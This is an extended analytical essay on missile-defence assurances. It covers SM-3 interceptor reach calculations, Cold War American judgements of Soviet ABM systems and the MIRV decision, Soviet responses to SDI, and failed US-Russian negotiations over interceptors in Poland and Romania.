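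According to Sankaran's RAND study, SM-3 IIAs on ships in the North Sea and the Barents Sea could reach most Russian ICBMs if launched without delay, missing only those from the three easternmost fields. With a delay of 120 seconds, they could not reach any. Because the margin is only tens of seconds, the ICBMs' head start in the model deserves more attention here than it does for Poland.

The burnout velocities are assumptions too. Washington has not published the SM-3's speed, though it offered to let Russian experts measure it with their own equipment during a test. Sankaran doubted that Russia needed the offer, since its early-warning radars could probably estimate the speed.

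These studies are also less independent of one another than they may appear. Sankaran did the calculations for the joint committees, under their supervision, using methods much like those in his RAND report. Dean Wilkening, an American physicist who examined the same question in *Does Missile Defense in Europe Threaten Russia?* (2012), reviewed that report. The report also drew on his article for one input, the estimate that a British radar at Fylingdales would start tracking a Russian ICBM about three minutes after launch. An earlier American academies' study, from 2012, is better corroboration. It concluded that no interceptor based in Europe with a speed of 5 kilometres per second or less could engage Russia's ICBMs or submarine-launched missiles.

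### Where the critics differ

The best-known challenge came from the physicists Yousaf Butt and Theodore Postol, whose *Upsetting the Reset* (2011) set out what they called the technical basis of Russian concern. An accompanying fact sheet, the Federation of American Scientists' *The Technical Basis for Russian Concern over NATO Missile Defense* (2011), counted roughly 440 SM-3s that would eventually be based on 43 ships and at the two land sites. It gave the later interceptors a burnout velocity of 4.5 to 5.5 kilometres per second and described them as "theoretically capable" of interception.

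Much of the disagreement with Sankaran arises because the two sides were describing different systems. In 2011 the plan still had a fourth phase, which would have put a faster interceptor, the SM-3 IIB, in Poland. The Obama administration cancelled that phase in March 2013, officially because of development problems and a lack of money. Sankaran's main conclusions concern the plan without it. His own model partly supports the critics on the earlier plan. With no delay, a 5.5 km/s interceptor in Poland could have reached ICBMs flying to Washington from the five westernmost Russian sites, although Russia could still have fired from at least nine others. Even the 4.5 km/s version could have reached missiles from two sites, Kozelsk and Tatishchevo, if they were heading for Washington, but not if they were heading for San Francisco.

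The word "theoretically" also matters, because an interceptor that works only with zero delay is theoretically capable, but Sankaran would call it harmless since no defence can fire that quickly. Butt and Postol did not think the system would do much in practice either. Foreign Policy Blogs' *NATO Nuclear Defenses* (2011) quotes their report as finding that this kind of defence "would not alter the fundamental deterrence equation" with Russia, though it would still arouse Russian suspicion. They and Sankaran therefore agreed about deterrence but differed over how much attention a cautious Russian planner would pay to a theoretical capability.

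Critics had a better case against the plan that Obama replaced, the Bush administration's proposal to put ten ground-based interceptors in Poland. Lewis and Postol examined the technological basis of Russian objections to it in *European Missile Defense*. The joint committees later put the interceptors' burnout velocity at 5.5 to 6 kilometres per second and accepted that they could, at least in theory, have reached Russian ICBMs. American and Russian experts therefore agreed that the interceptors in Obama's plan could not reach the Vypolzovo missile, but that those in Bush's plan might have. Ten interceptors would still have made little difference to a large Russian attack.

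Russian officials disagreed in public, but two Russian generals, Viktor Yesin and Yevgeny Savostyanov, published an analysis in 2012 whose English title is *Russian Experts Conclude European BMD Will Have No Significant Effect on RVSN* (BMD is ballistic missile defence, and the RVSN are Russia's Strategic Missile Forces). According to Sankaran's summary, the Russian experts found that interceptors in Romania could never reach an ICBM bound for America, and those in Poland could reach only missiles from Kozelsk heading for the East Coast. Ship-based interceptors might threaten missiles from other western bases, but the experts thought the interceptors of the time could not reach them.

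If some Russian generals had done the calculations and reached the American conclusion, ignorance cannot explain why Moscow kept objecting. Podvig (2012), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argued that American defences were largely irrelevant to Russia's security and that domestic politics was the biggest reason for the opposition. Alternatively, Moscow may have been worried about what might follow the planned system, which calculations about a 4.5 km/s interceptor could not settle. Dmitry Medvedev, then prime minister, said in 2013 that he did not want politicians in 2019 or 2020 to make decisions that would restart the arms race.

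### Counting the warheads that get through

A finding that an interceptor lacks reach has a major advantage as an assurance, because it holds however many missiles survive a first strike. If an interceptor at Redzikowo cannot catch a missile from Vypolzovo, it cannot do so even when only one missile survives. Washington cannot make this argument about its ground-based interceptors, which can reach ICBMs, so it has to argue from the number of interceptors relative to surviving missiles.

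The following illustrative figures use the earlier formula for missiles that get through. They assume 44 interceptors, with two fired at each warhead, so the defence can engage 22 warheads. If each interceptor works with probability q, independently of the other, the chance of stopping an engaged warhead is 1 − (1 − q)².

| Surviving warheads | Each interceptor works half the time | Each works nine times in ten |
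|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 get through | 0.2 get through |
| 200 | about 184 get through | about 178 get through |

In the bottom row, making the interceptors far more reliable saves only about five targets out of more than 180, because the defence runs out of interceptors. In the top row, reliability largely determines the outcome. The attacker should expect five nuclear explosions on its territory at the lower reliability, but has about an 82 per cent chance that no warhead arrives at the higher one.

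Suppose that Russia has 1,400 warheads on long-range missiles and China has 172, the number in the earlier example, and that a first strike destroys nine-tenths of each force. Russia keeps 140 warheads. Even if the 44 American interceptors each work nine times in ten, about 118 warheads get through, and it is hard to imagine an American president accepting that. China keeps 17, and there is roughly a five-in-six chance that none gets through. The same American briefing about these interceptors ought therefore to reassure Russia but not China.

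The argument also gets stronger as the rival builds more weapons. If China had 600 warheads and lost nine-tenths of them, it would keep 60, and about 38 would get through. China could therefore make the American assurance true by building more missiles, but an assurance is meant to persuade a rival that it doesn't need to build them.

Nobody outside a war can know q, the rate at which interceptors work, and each side has reason to choose a different value. An American leader considering a first strike would have to worry that the interceptors might work only half the time or less, while a Chinese planner has to worry that they might work nine times in ten. Both can use the same formula correctly, and the American will be deterred while the Chinese planner is alarmed. This is fairly stable in a crisis, since neither side is confident of winning, but it is bad for arms control because the alarmed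 side keeps building weapons.

The assumption that interceptors fail independently is also weak. If a decoy that fools the first interceptor always fools the second, firing two is no better than firing one. Against 20 warheads, ten would then get through at the lower reliability and two at the higher. This calculation therefore depends heavily on decoys, which the calculation for Poland could safely ignore. The effect should reassure a rival that has good decoys, but less so if it suspects the defence has learned to recognise them.

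### How an assurance expires

American officials dismissed Russian worries about the SM-3 by saying that its speed and location ruled out intercepting Russian ICBMs. A test on 16 November 2020 undercut that argument. The US Missile Defense Agency fired an SM-3 IIA from a ship, and Vice Admiral Jon Hill, the agency's director, said afterwards that the interceptor had made a large manoeuvre to hit the ICBM-class target despite considerable uncertainty about the target's path. In June 2021 the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, reportedly authorised the transfer of 11 SM-3 IIAs from research to deployment.

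The test refuted the looser claim that the SM-3 was not a weapon against ICBMs, but not the calculation for Poland. A 4.5 km/s interceptor at Redzikowo would still be too late to catch the missile from Vypolzovo. An interceptor on a ship near the American coast, however, would not have to chase the missile across the Baltic. The Pentagon's 2019 Missile Defense Review noted that such ships could move into position quickly in a crisis. An assurance that depends on where interceptors are located therefore holds only as long as they stay there.

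In the 1990s, Washington and Moscow tried to stop this kind of slippage by working out a line between regional defences, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed, and defences of a whole homeland, which it restricted. According to Sankaran's 2025 article, the line put the threshold for an interceptor at 3 kilometres per second and barred tests against targets with a range above 3,500 kilometres or a speed above 5 kilometres per second. The SM-3s in Europe are faster than the threshold, and the 2020 test went well beyond the limit on targets.

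Sankaran's explanation is "technology creep", the development of weapons with surprisingly powerful capabilities before policymakers have debated how these would affect strategic stability. Engineers, project managers and military services each want a slightly better component. Each gain is small, and political leaders seldom examine the gains together. His Cold War example is the accuracy of American ICBMs. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent decades refining inertial guidance, which steers a vehicle by measuring its own motion. Draper and his colleagues would have been just as happy to improve navigation for airliners, but the Air Force was the customer willing to pay. The missiles eventually became accurate enough to make Soviet leaders fear a first strike.

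Such gains can accumulate without any change to the interceptor. The new naval radar is nearly a hundred times more sensitive, which roughly triples the range at which it can track an object, because range grows only with the fourth root of sensitivity. The Navy has also enabled ships to guide an interceptor with data from distant sensors, and Hill testified that this increased the area a ship could defend sevenfold. Better sensors shorten the delay in step 3 of the calculation or let the defence engage a missile that the ship's own radar cannot detect.

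In 2013 Sankaran relied partly on the absence of such sensors. He noted that SM-3 IIBs on northern ships could have reached Russian ICBMs if a planned satellite system had cut the delay below 155 seconds, and he found the cancellation of both programmes reassuring. By 2019 the United States had set up the Space Development Agency, which aims to launch 550 satellites, some of them to track missiles. The joint committees' work suggests a limit to what satellites can do, because no sensor can predict an ICBM's path until its engines stop. Still, a fact behind a careful calculation can change within a few years.

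Tactics can also change how many retaliating warheads get through. In September 2021 the Missile Defense Agency tested whether a ground-based interceptor could support a "shoot-look-shoot" approach, in which the defence fires one interceptor, checks the result and fires again only if it missed. If 40 warheads are incoming, each interceptor works nine times in ten and the defence fires two at each warhead, 44 interceptors would let about 18 warheads through. With shoot-look-shoot they would let through about one, provided that there was time for a second shot and the defence could tell a hit from a miss. An official statement that the United States had 44 interceptors would be accurate in either case.

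More interceptors would have a similar effect. Sankaran cites plans to buy 12 SM-3 IIAs a year from 2025 to 2029. If 100 of them were near American coasts and worked as well as the ground-based interceptors, the defence could fire two interceptors at each of 72 warheads. In the example above, the expected number of China's 60 surviving warheads getting through would fall from 38 to 0.6.

Technology creep is a good explanation for the radar, which outperformed the Navy's own requirement, but a weaker one for the 2020 test. Congress passed a law ordering the Missile Defense Agency to find out whether the SM-3 IIA could defeat an ICBM, a public political decision justified by North Korea's progress. Sankaran does expect the promoters of new weapons to invoke outside threats, but here legislators deliberately ordered the test. The distinction may matter little to planners in Beijing or Moscow,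 who see the same growth in capability either way.

The main reply is that one scripted test does not prove an operational capability. The agency chose the day, target and geometry, whereas a real attacker would send several missiles with countermeasures. Sankaran himself urges caution, noting that parts of the SM-3 IIA were implicated in the failure of another American interceptor programme and that the test may have demonstrated much less than its supporters claim. The new naval radar is also poorly suited to telling warheads from decoys, although data from other radars could help.

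All this is a good reason for an American president not to rely on the SM-3 IIA against ICBMs, but a weaker reason for a Chinese planner to ignore the interceptor, since that planner is choosing forces for the 2040s and a first success usually leads to more tests. A rival can reasonably believe both that the interceptor would perform badly today and that the earlier assurance understated its potential. Narrow claims that specify a site, a speed and a trajectory, like the Polish result, are the most likely to survive further testing.

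## Archives: how Washington and Moscow judged each other's defences in the Cold War

In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building missile defences, which worried the United States. American officials recorded their private judgements in papers for the president and for one another, and the government has since declassified many of them. The papers show what happened when American analysts worked out for themselves that a Soviet defence was weak. They cannot show how Washington would have received an assurance that the defences were harmless, because Moscow offered none.

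### What American intelligence knew

In July 1964, spy satellite film revealed two launch sites under construction with an unfamiliar layout, one of them near Tallinn in Soviet Estonia. Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain* traces the seven-year argument that followed. The pictures showed roads, fences and launch positions but no missile or radar, so analysts could not tell whether the "Tallinn system" would shoot down aircraft or ballistic missiles.

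The purpose of another Soviet system, around Moscow, was clear. Its interceptor, which the Americans called Galosh, appeared in a parade in November 1964, and the announcer boasted that it could intercept ballistic missiles "at great distances". A year later American analysts still did not know how the system would perform. In the CIA's *NIE 11-3-65*, they thought that the Soviet Union could have defences around 20 to 30 areas by 1975. (An NIE, or National Intelligence Estimate, gave the agreed view of the American intelligence agencies, and agency heads who disagreed could say so in footnotes.)

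By late 1966 the Moscow system looked much less impressive. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, a paper on whether to build an American defence called Nike-X, McNamara described the Moscow system's weaknesses. It would have 96 launchers by 1970 or 1971. Its local radars turned mechanically, a design the United States had given up for missile defence because it could track too few objects at once. Reloading a launcher would take 10 to 30 minutes, perhaps too long to help in a single attack. According to the intelligence estimate McNamara quoted, the system could handle a small attack by the missiles then in service but not a very heavy one, and it did not cover every direction from which American submarines could fire. McNamara also discounted the Moscow interceptors in testimony to Congress, according to *U.S. Nuclear Power*, a March 1967 press report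 in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

The Tallinn system worried planners more because it was so large. The Soviet Union eventually built it at over 100 sites with 18 to 30 launchers each, or about 1,800 to 3,000 launchers in total. Even a slight ability to stop missiles might have mattered at that scale.

In August 1967 the CIA argued that the Tallinn system could defend only against aircraft and cruise missiles. Its analysts had earlier reported a wingless missile at a test site, which suggested a weapon for use above the atmosphere. They now realised that a shadow had misled them and that the missile had wings, which are useful only in air. The radars resembled those of older anti-aircraft systems, and no site had facilities for the nuclear warheads that an interceptor of the time seemed to need.

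The armed services were not all convinced. In that year's estimate, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency thought an anti-missile capability unlikely but could not rule it out. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought the system could probably defend whole areas against missiles, even without help from the large Soviet radars, while the Navy's intelligence chief thought its capability negligible. A CIA officer pointed out in an internal memo that outside interests had shaped these positions. The Air Force stood to gain a new missile if the threat was real, but it also had an honest reason to worry, because its missiles had to get through any Soviet defence. Manteuffel adds that the Soviet sites did not face the waters from which the Navy's submarines would fire.

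The October 1968 estimate, since published by the State Department as *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, still called it "unlikely" that the Tallinn system had an anti-missile capability at the time, but did not exclude it. The agencies also reported that the Soviet Union had apparently cut back its deployment around Moscow, and they did not think it could build a national defence against the full American force by 1978. The last dissent over Tallinn ended in 1971. The CIA had been right that the missile could not intercept ballistic missiles.

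### Planning for more than the evidence supported

The Pentagon also sized its forces against threats beyond these estimates. According to a Pentagon letter of the late 1960s, published by the State Department, planners first tested American forces against the upper end of the intelligence projections for each part of the Soviet forces. They then tested them against a "greater-than-expected threat", one "specifically designed to take away our deterrent capability". If American forces fell short, the planners looked for additions that would make up the shortfall, worked out how long each would take to build, and recommended starting work in time.

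The planners began with the American force and asked what would defeat it, so a larger American force called for a larger imaginary defence, however feeble the real one was. Intelligence about the real Soviet system could therefore do little to shrink the threat. But in another *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, on the forces to buy for 1968 to 1972, McNamara wrote that still more extreme threats were so unlikely, given Soviet technology and the cost, that they justified no further action.

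The planning case in the same memorandum went far beyond the evidence. It assumed that by 1972 the Soviet Union might have 2,475 reliable long-range interceptors and 1,800 short-range ones, a total more than forty times the 96 launchers expected around Moscow. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles at sea. If each missile carried one warhead and each interceptor stopped one, the Moscow system could have stopped 96 of the 1,656 warheads, while the defence assumed in the memorandum could have stopped them all.

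The remedy was to use MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let each missile carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. McNamara recommended 400 new Minuteman missiles with three warheads each, and a new submarine missile, Poseidon, for 31 submarines. With a typical load of ten warheads per Poseidon, the whole missile force would carry nearly 7,000 warheads, enough to exhaust even the hypothetical heavy Soviet defence if most of them survived a first strike. The memorandum ties Poseidon directly to this "higher-than-expected" defence, not to the one that American intelligence expected.

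At a press conference on 3 April 1967, McNamara said that the evidence did not make much difference. He knew the evidence well but would not base the size of the force on it. He treated Soviet intentions the same way in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech that September. He believed that Moscow was not seriously seeking the ability to disarm the United States, but he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant because America would keep its ability to retaliate either way. The following April, John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, told a Senate subcommittee that MIRV was meant to keep the United States ahead of "the possible things that we can imagine they might do" (quoted in Sankaran).

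By the end of the 1960s, American forces could destroy 50 per cent of the Soviet population and 80 per cent of Soviet industry, according to figures Sankaran takes from Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith's book on Pentagon planning. The Pentagon had judged that destroying 20 per cent of the population and 50 per cent of industry would be enough to deter an attack. Some margin was sensible, since a Soviet first strike would destroy some American weapons and others would fail. But the margin became so wide that intelligence about Soviet missile defences almost stopped mattering. A top-secret American paper, *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, found little need for information on them, because the United States had already built or planned enough to overwhelm a far greater defence than its intelligence agencies expected. The main exceptions were possible surprises, such as an upgrade that would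 let the Tallinn system stop missiles.

Fear of Soviet defences was not the only reason for MIRV. Three warheads on one missile cost less than three missiles, and the Air Force wanted the new Minuteman. Planners also had more reason to hedge against Soviet defences than it may seem. The CIA's history, *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, concedes that estimates in the 1960s tended to underestimate Soviet missile forces. McNamara told Johnson in 1966 that the Soviet Union was deploying protected missiles faster than the previous year's estimate had forecast, though no faster than its "higher than expected" case. Because the pessimistic forecast for Soviet missiles had come closer to the truth, planners had some reason to distrust the moderate forecast for Soviet interceptors.

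Waiting for better evidence would have been risky too. Manteuffel dates the basic decision on MIRV to November 1964, four months after the first pictures of Tallinn, and the first Minuteman missiles with multiple warheads entered service in 1970. If Washington had waited until the agencies agreed in 1971, and the Air Force had been right, its response would have come years late.

A Soviet technical briefing would therefore probably not have changed American plans. The CIA had no motive to deceive the Pentagon about Tallinn, and its conclusion still did not stop MIRV. The Pentagon could have dismissed the same facts much more easily if they had come from a Soviet general. Examining the missile itself might have settled the argument about its wings and warhead some years earlier, but not the argument about what the Soviet Union could build by 1975.

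McNamara's private papers suggest that he understood the Soviet side of the problem, though he continued to plan for the worst. He wrote that Moscow seemed to see American forces as a potential first-strike threat, and that it would have to add missiles if the United States built a heavy defence. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records that he made the same point publicly in September 1967, when he announced a limited American defence and blamed the arms race on an "action-reaction phenomenon".

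### Moscow's first reaction to Star Wars

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly called Star Wars. It would look for ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, including with lasers and other beam weapons in space. Soviet leaders immediately accused him of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after an American first strike. American intelligence was reasoning the same way about Soviet defences at the time.

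*The Strategic Offense Initiative*, in Physics Today, points out that writing on SDI long relied almost entirely on American sources. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party secretary who oversaw the defence industry. The papers suggest that public alarm came well before any private analysis. The Military Industrial Commission, which supervised weapons programmes, scheduled about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, none of them about the American plan. The leaders may still have been sincere. Officials had little to analyse because SDI did not formally exist until 1984, and they were already worried about new American missiles in Europe. But the first protests were clearly not based on a technical finding that the shield would work.

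When Soviet experts studied the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), they were sceptical. A Soviet programme to destroy warheads with powerful lasers had ended in 1978 after the lasers proved inadequate. A secret commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Velikhov also led a group of Soviet scientists who worked with American colleagues and published reports on SDI. Podvig thinks the secret and public conclusions were almost certainly very close, though the commission's main finding concerned how long the weapons would take. Detailed Soviet plans for countering SDI cheaply came later.

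The scepticism did not moderate Soviet policy at first either. On 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two huge research programmes on missile defence and space weapons, one for ground-based systems and one for space-based systems. They were meant to give the Soviet Union the technical means to build a layered defence by 1995 if it needed one. Velikhov's finding did little to prevent this, because the defence industry wanted the work and internal reports had recommended continued research on beam weapons anyway. Officials who feared that missile defences would be destabilising had no alternative to offer.

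The programmes were less of a response to SDI than they appeared. Most of the projects already existed, and the industry had added nearly every Soviet satellite and launcher to the list, including the Mir space station, probably to secure its funding. Soviet designers could use American pressure to argue for things they already wanted to build, much as the US Air Force could use the Tallinn system.

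### From copying the shield to defeating it

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered Reagan deep cuts in offensive weapons if the United States kept SDI in the laboratory. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew the offer.

Reagan had tried to meet the objection by promising to share the technology with the Soviet Union once it worked. Gorbachev replied that he could not take this promise seriously from a country that would not share even oil-drilling equipment or dairy machinery. His scepticism was reasonable, because the technology would not be ready until long after Reagan had left office, and a later president could refuse to share it for fear that the Soviet Union might learn to defeat it.

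On 14 October, two days after the summit, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on countermeasures. Their proposals reached the Defence Council in July 1987, and the leadership approved them soon afterwards. One programme aimed to get missiles through a defence, and the other to attack its satellites.

A shield in space would work best against a missile in its first few minutes of flight, while its engines were burning and its warheads were still together. Soviet designers proposed engines that burned out sooner, coatings that absorbed heat, and missiles that rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. They also studied fitting the largest Soviet missile with eight separate second stages, giving the defence eight targets early in the flight. For warheads that survived this stage, they proposed better decoys and vehicles that could manoeuvre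 or glide. Most of the measures used proven technology, and Podvig describes them as relatively inexpensive.

The Soviet Union never deployed the measures in the missile programme. They were contingency plans in case the arms talks failed or the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and designers could build them into the next generation of missiles in the mid-1990s. That was soon enough if Velikhov's commission was right about American prototypes. The commission's forecast had not stopped the programmes of 1985, but it was important because it let Moscow prepare a response without having to build one yet.

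The Soviet space laser Skif was meant to preserve the strategic balance, but it became an embarrassment in the arms talks. In 1985 the leadership ordered designers to hurry a mock-up into orbit. In February 1987 officials cancelled the onboard experiments that might have looked like weapons tests, and the Politburo approved the May launch only at the last moment. A software error then sent the spacecraft back into the atmosphere, and by September all work on its successor had stopped.

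### Did Soviet experts calm Gorbachev?

At the end of February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that an agreement on intermediate-range missiles in Europe be tied to limits on the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington that December. Podvig argues that Soviet plans to counter SDI, together with a better understanding of what it could do, gave Soviet leaders the confidence to go ahead with arms reductions. If so, a state's own experts may be able to reduce its leaders' fear of a rival's defences when the rival's assurances cannot.

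The dates roughly fit. The countermeasure programmes seem to have taken their final shape by the end of 1986, shortly before Gorbachev's announcement, but the Defence Council did not see them until five months after it. Gorbachev may have known enough about the plans by February, or he may have changed course for other reasons and found the plans useful afterwards. The agreement he separated from SDI was also an easy one to concede. Intermediate-range missiles in Europe could not reach the American mainland, so giving them up would have made little difference to Soviet retaliation even if SDI had worked perfectly. Podvig's finding that Moscow in effect dropped SDI as an issue at the Washington summit is better evidence that Moscow was calm about it, since talks on long-range missiles were still under way.

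A popular rival explanation is that SDI frightened the Soviet Union into concessions by threatening an arms race it could not afford. According to *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has always felt that the programme played some part in ending the Cold War. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered large cuts in return for limits on SDI, which can seem to support this explanation. But Podvig thinks Gorbachev wanted the cuts for their own sake, and that SDI stood in the way because Soviet officials thought it unsafe to reduce missiles while the other side was free to build a shield. The Soviet Union had not softened its main positions when it returned to arms talks after SDI began, and Podvig found no sign that it ever considered trading missiles for limits on SDI.

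The economic part of the explanation is weaker still. Military spending was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy, but the response to SDI added little to that burden because most of it consisted of old projects or paper studies. In the internal discussions that Podvig examined, moving resources to civilian use did not become prominent until about 1988, after the main decisions about SDI.

Gorbachev's wish for arms control is harder to separate from the influence of his experts. Velikhov's commission had already doubted SDI when the leadership approved the programmes of July 1985, so expert doubt alone did not decide the matter. By 1987 the leaders also had a detailed plan for defeating a shield and were negotiating seriously with Washington. Podvig thinks the plan made the negotiation safer, while the negotiation weakened the case for expensive weapons. Kataev's papers cannot show which mattered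 more. He was an official who dealt with the defence industry, and his papers are a better guide to what designers proposed than to why Gorbachev decided as he did.

Some of the reassurance that Soviet leaders trusted may also have come from the United States, though not from the government that was building the shield. Velikhov's public group worked closely with American scientists, and those contacts may have helped to shape its conclusions.

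Comparing the United States in the 1960s with the Soviet Union in 1987 suggests that experts may do more to restrain a leader by showing that there is time to wait than by showing that the rival's system is weak. McNamara told Johnson that the United States already had the technology to counter any change the Soviet Union was likely to make in its defences. He trusted his countermeasures as much as the Soviet designers of 1987 trusted theirs, but the United States built its countermeasures, while the Soviet Union kept most of its own on paper. When McNamara wrote, Soviet crews were already putting up launchers around Moscow, and the Tallinn sites were spreading. SDI was still research, and Soviet experts did not expect weapons from it for more than a decade.

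Some of the work continued even after leaders became calmer. In 1989 the Soviet Union cancelled the new missile in its Albatros project but kept the gliding warhead, which designers had promoted as a way past American defences, and tested it twice in 1990. Russia tested the warhead again in February 2004 and presented it as part of its answer to a new American missile defence.

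## Case histories: assurances offered to Russia over Europe and to China over Korea

By 2007 the United States had interceptors in silos in Alaska and California and wanted a third site in Europe. The George W. Bush administration proposed putting ten interceptors in Poland and a tracking radar in the Czech Republic to stop missiles that Iran might one day fire at America. Vladimir Putin objected at a security conference in Munich that February. Weitz (2010), in *Illusive Visions and Practical Realities*, quotes him as conceding that the American system was "ineffective" for the time being. But Putin complained that nobody knew whether it would stay that way, and that if it ever worked it would neutralise Russia's nuclear forces.

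American officials at first assumed that the Russians were sincerely mistaken and tried to correct them. They explained that the system's only target was Iran, and that it had too few interceptors to threaten Russia unless Washington greatly expanded it. They were right, but they also conceded Putin's point, because he was worried about expansion.

The Russians also disliked the way the Americans consulted them. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov complained that Washington made its decisions first and then expected others to accept them. Russia's envoy to NATO, General Konstantin Totsky, wanted experts from both sides to exchange views instead of sitting through presentations. Other officials found that the briefings lacked detail.

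As Russia kept objecting, the Americans came to believe that Moscow understood the interceptors were harmless, and they looked for other motives, such as justifying a larger defence budget, rallying nationalists or resisting NATO's enlargement. Polish and Czech ministers thought Russia was claiming a sphere of influence. Russian experts admitted that Russia's missiles could overwhelm ten interceptors, but they said that the United States could easily add more and had never stated a limit. Knowing that the first ten were harmless was therefore not proof of bad faith, because Russia could still have feared that more would follow.

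### Inspectors, hosts and an unspecified cap

In June 2007 Putin countered by offering to share data from Russia's early-warning radar at Gabala, in Azerbaijan, if Washington froze its plans for Poland and the Czech Republic. A month later he added a new radar in southern Russia to the offer. The Bush administration wanted the data but would not accept the freeze, and it said these radars could not direct a battle as the Czech one could. Weitz describes two further objections that American officials preferred not to discuss in public. A jointly run system might delay a decision that had to be made within minutes. It would also teach Russia how the American defence worked, and that knowledge might reach Iran or North Korea.

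Over the next year Washington offered much more than briefings. It proposed letting Russian personnel inspect the two sites, if the Poles and Czechs agreed, and visit missile-defence sites in the United States. Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, said the sites would not become operational until Iranian flight tests had shown that Iran could threaten Europe. American officials also said they would negotiate limits on the number of interceptors, and they discussed constraints on what the system could do.

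In theory, offers of this kind should reassure a rival better than explanations do, but these offers failed, largely because the two sides could not agree on the details. Washington had in mind short-notice visits by designated officials from the Russian embassies in Warsaw and Prague. After a summit at Sochi in April 2008, Lavrov insisted that Russians should be at the sites permanently, watching operations "second-by-second". Polish and Czech leaders were already annoyed that Washington had not consulted them before making the proposal, and they remembered Russian and Soviet occupations. They ruled out a permanent presence but said they would consider temporary visits if their own inspectors could visit Russian sites, a condition Moscow refused.

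Coe and Vaynman's model of inspection has two states, one that builds and one that monitors. In Europe, the United States was fairly willing to let Russia inspect its planned missile defence sites, but the sites were on allies' territory. The host states feared Russia more than the United States did, and Russia would not open its own sites in return. A similar problem can arise wherever a state puts its defences on an ally's territory.

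The proposed cap failed because its terms were vague. According to Weitz, Washington never specified how widely the limits would apply, how long they would last, or whether they would cover joint research with allies such as Japan. Russian planners could not calculate how many warheads would get through a defence of unstated size. The promise to wait for Iranian tests depended on a judgement about Iran, and Russians and Americans had disagreed about Iran for years. Lavrov also wanted legally binding commitments, because he judged other states by their "potential, not intentions". Many American officials opposed binding limits because they wanted to be able to respond quickly if Iran's missiles improved.

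### From a new plan to a new declaration

In September 2009 Barack Obama replaced the Bush plan with one based on the slower SM-3 interceptors described earlier. Moscow cautiously welcomed the change, and Sokov and Pomper (2013), in *The New US Plans for Missile Defense*, judge that it eased some Russian concerns. If they are right, the change of hardware eased concerns that two years of explanation had not. The relief was short-lived because the new plan called for faster interceptors in the later of its four phases.

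Russian negotiators tried and failed to limit American defences in New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Weitz cites this failure as one reason the treaty made only modest cuts, since Russia wanted to keep enough missiles to overwhelm future defences. Russia also said it could leave the treaty if American defences grew too capable. It then proposed dividing Europe into two sectors, with Russia defending one and NATO the other. NATO governments answered that only the alliance could be responsible for defending its members.

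By this time Russian officials had little patience with declarations. Lavrov said in March 2011 that Russia had heard the words "not directed against you" before and had still ended up with problems. He was apparently thinking of NATO's enlargement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Makes New Proposal on Missile Defense*. He wanted a legal commitment and said Russia would give one in return.

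Washington instead invited Russia to observe SM-3 launches. *US and NATO want Russia to host key parts of missile defense* (Physics Today) reported that Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, head of the Missile Defense Agency, made the offer in October 2011 so that Russian observers could "verify for themselves". Lavrov replied, according to The Moscow Times (2011), that Russia was being invited to watch the execution of a plan it considered a risk to its deterrent.

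The following March the Pentagon left open the possibility of giving Russia some secret data about the interceptors, but it had not decided whether to include burnout velocity, according to The Moscow Times' *Secret Data Offered for Missile Shield Approval* (2012). Ellen Tauscher, the State Department's envoy for missile defence, repeated the invitation to observe a test but said the offer did not include telemetry (the measurements a missile transmits in flight) or anything classified. Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov declined. The Moscow Times' *Russia Won't Accept Invitation to Observe U.S. Missile Test* (2012) reported that his government wanted more than one chance to observe the system.

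This refusal is weak evidence that Russia did not want to know the answer. Russia's own sensors could probably measure the interceptor's speed, as Sankaran pointed out, so a visit would have taught it little. Attending might also have put Russia at a disadvantage, because the United States could then have told European governments that the Russians had seen the evidence.

Moscow's alternative was a treaty with "military-technical" guarantees. Sankaran found only one public explanation of these guarantees, in an article by Sergey Rogov and other Russian experts. Under their proposal, the United States would alter the algorithms that ran its missile-defence radars and keep its missile-defence ships away from the paths of Russian missiles. Russia would station observers at American and NATO sites, and the two sides would set up a way to monitor compliance. Russian officials also asked for "objective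 criteria", which Pifer (2012), in *Missile Defense in Europe*, interprets as limits on the interceptors' numbers, speeds and locations, in effect a treaty on missile defence.

These demands matched Russia's stated fear well. The main weakness in the American calculations was that they held only while the interceptors stayed in place, and a limit on where ships could go would have dealt with that. But Washington would have had to give up a lot to meet the demands, because the ships had many other jobs around the world. Tauscher complained that Moscow wanted "a piece of paper they can point to" whenever an American ship entered certain waters or an interceptor reached a certain speed, according to the Arms Control Association. In her Moscow speech *Missile Defense* that May, she added that technical criteria would also restrict future defences against Iran and North Korea. The Senate had made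 clear when it approved New START that it would not accept limits on missile defence, so Obama probably could not have got a treaty containing them ratified even if he had wanted one.

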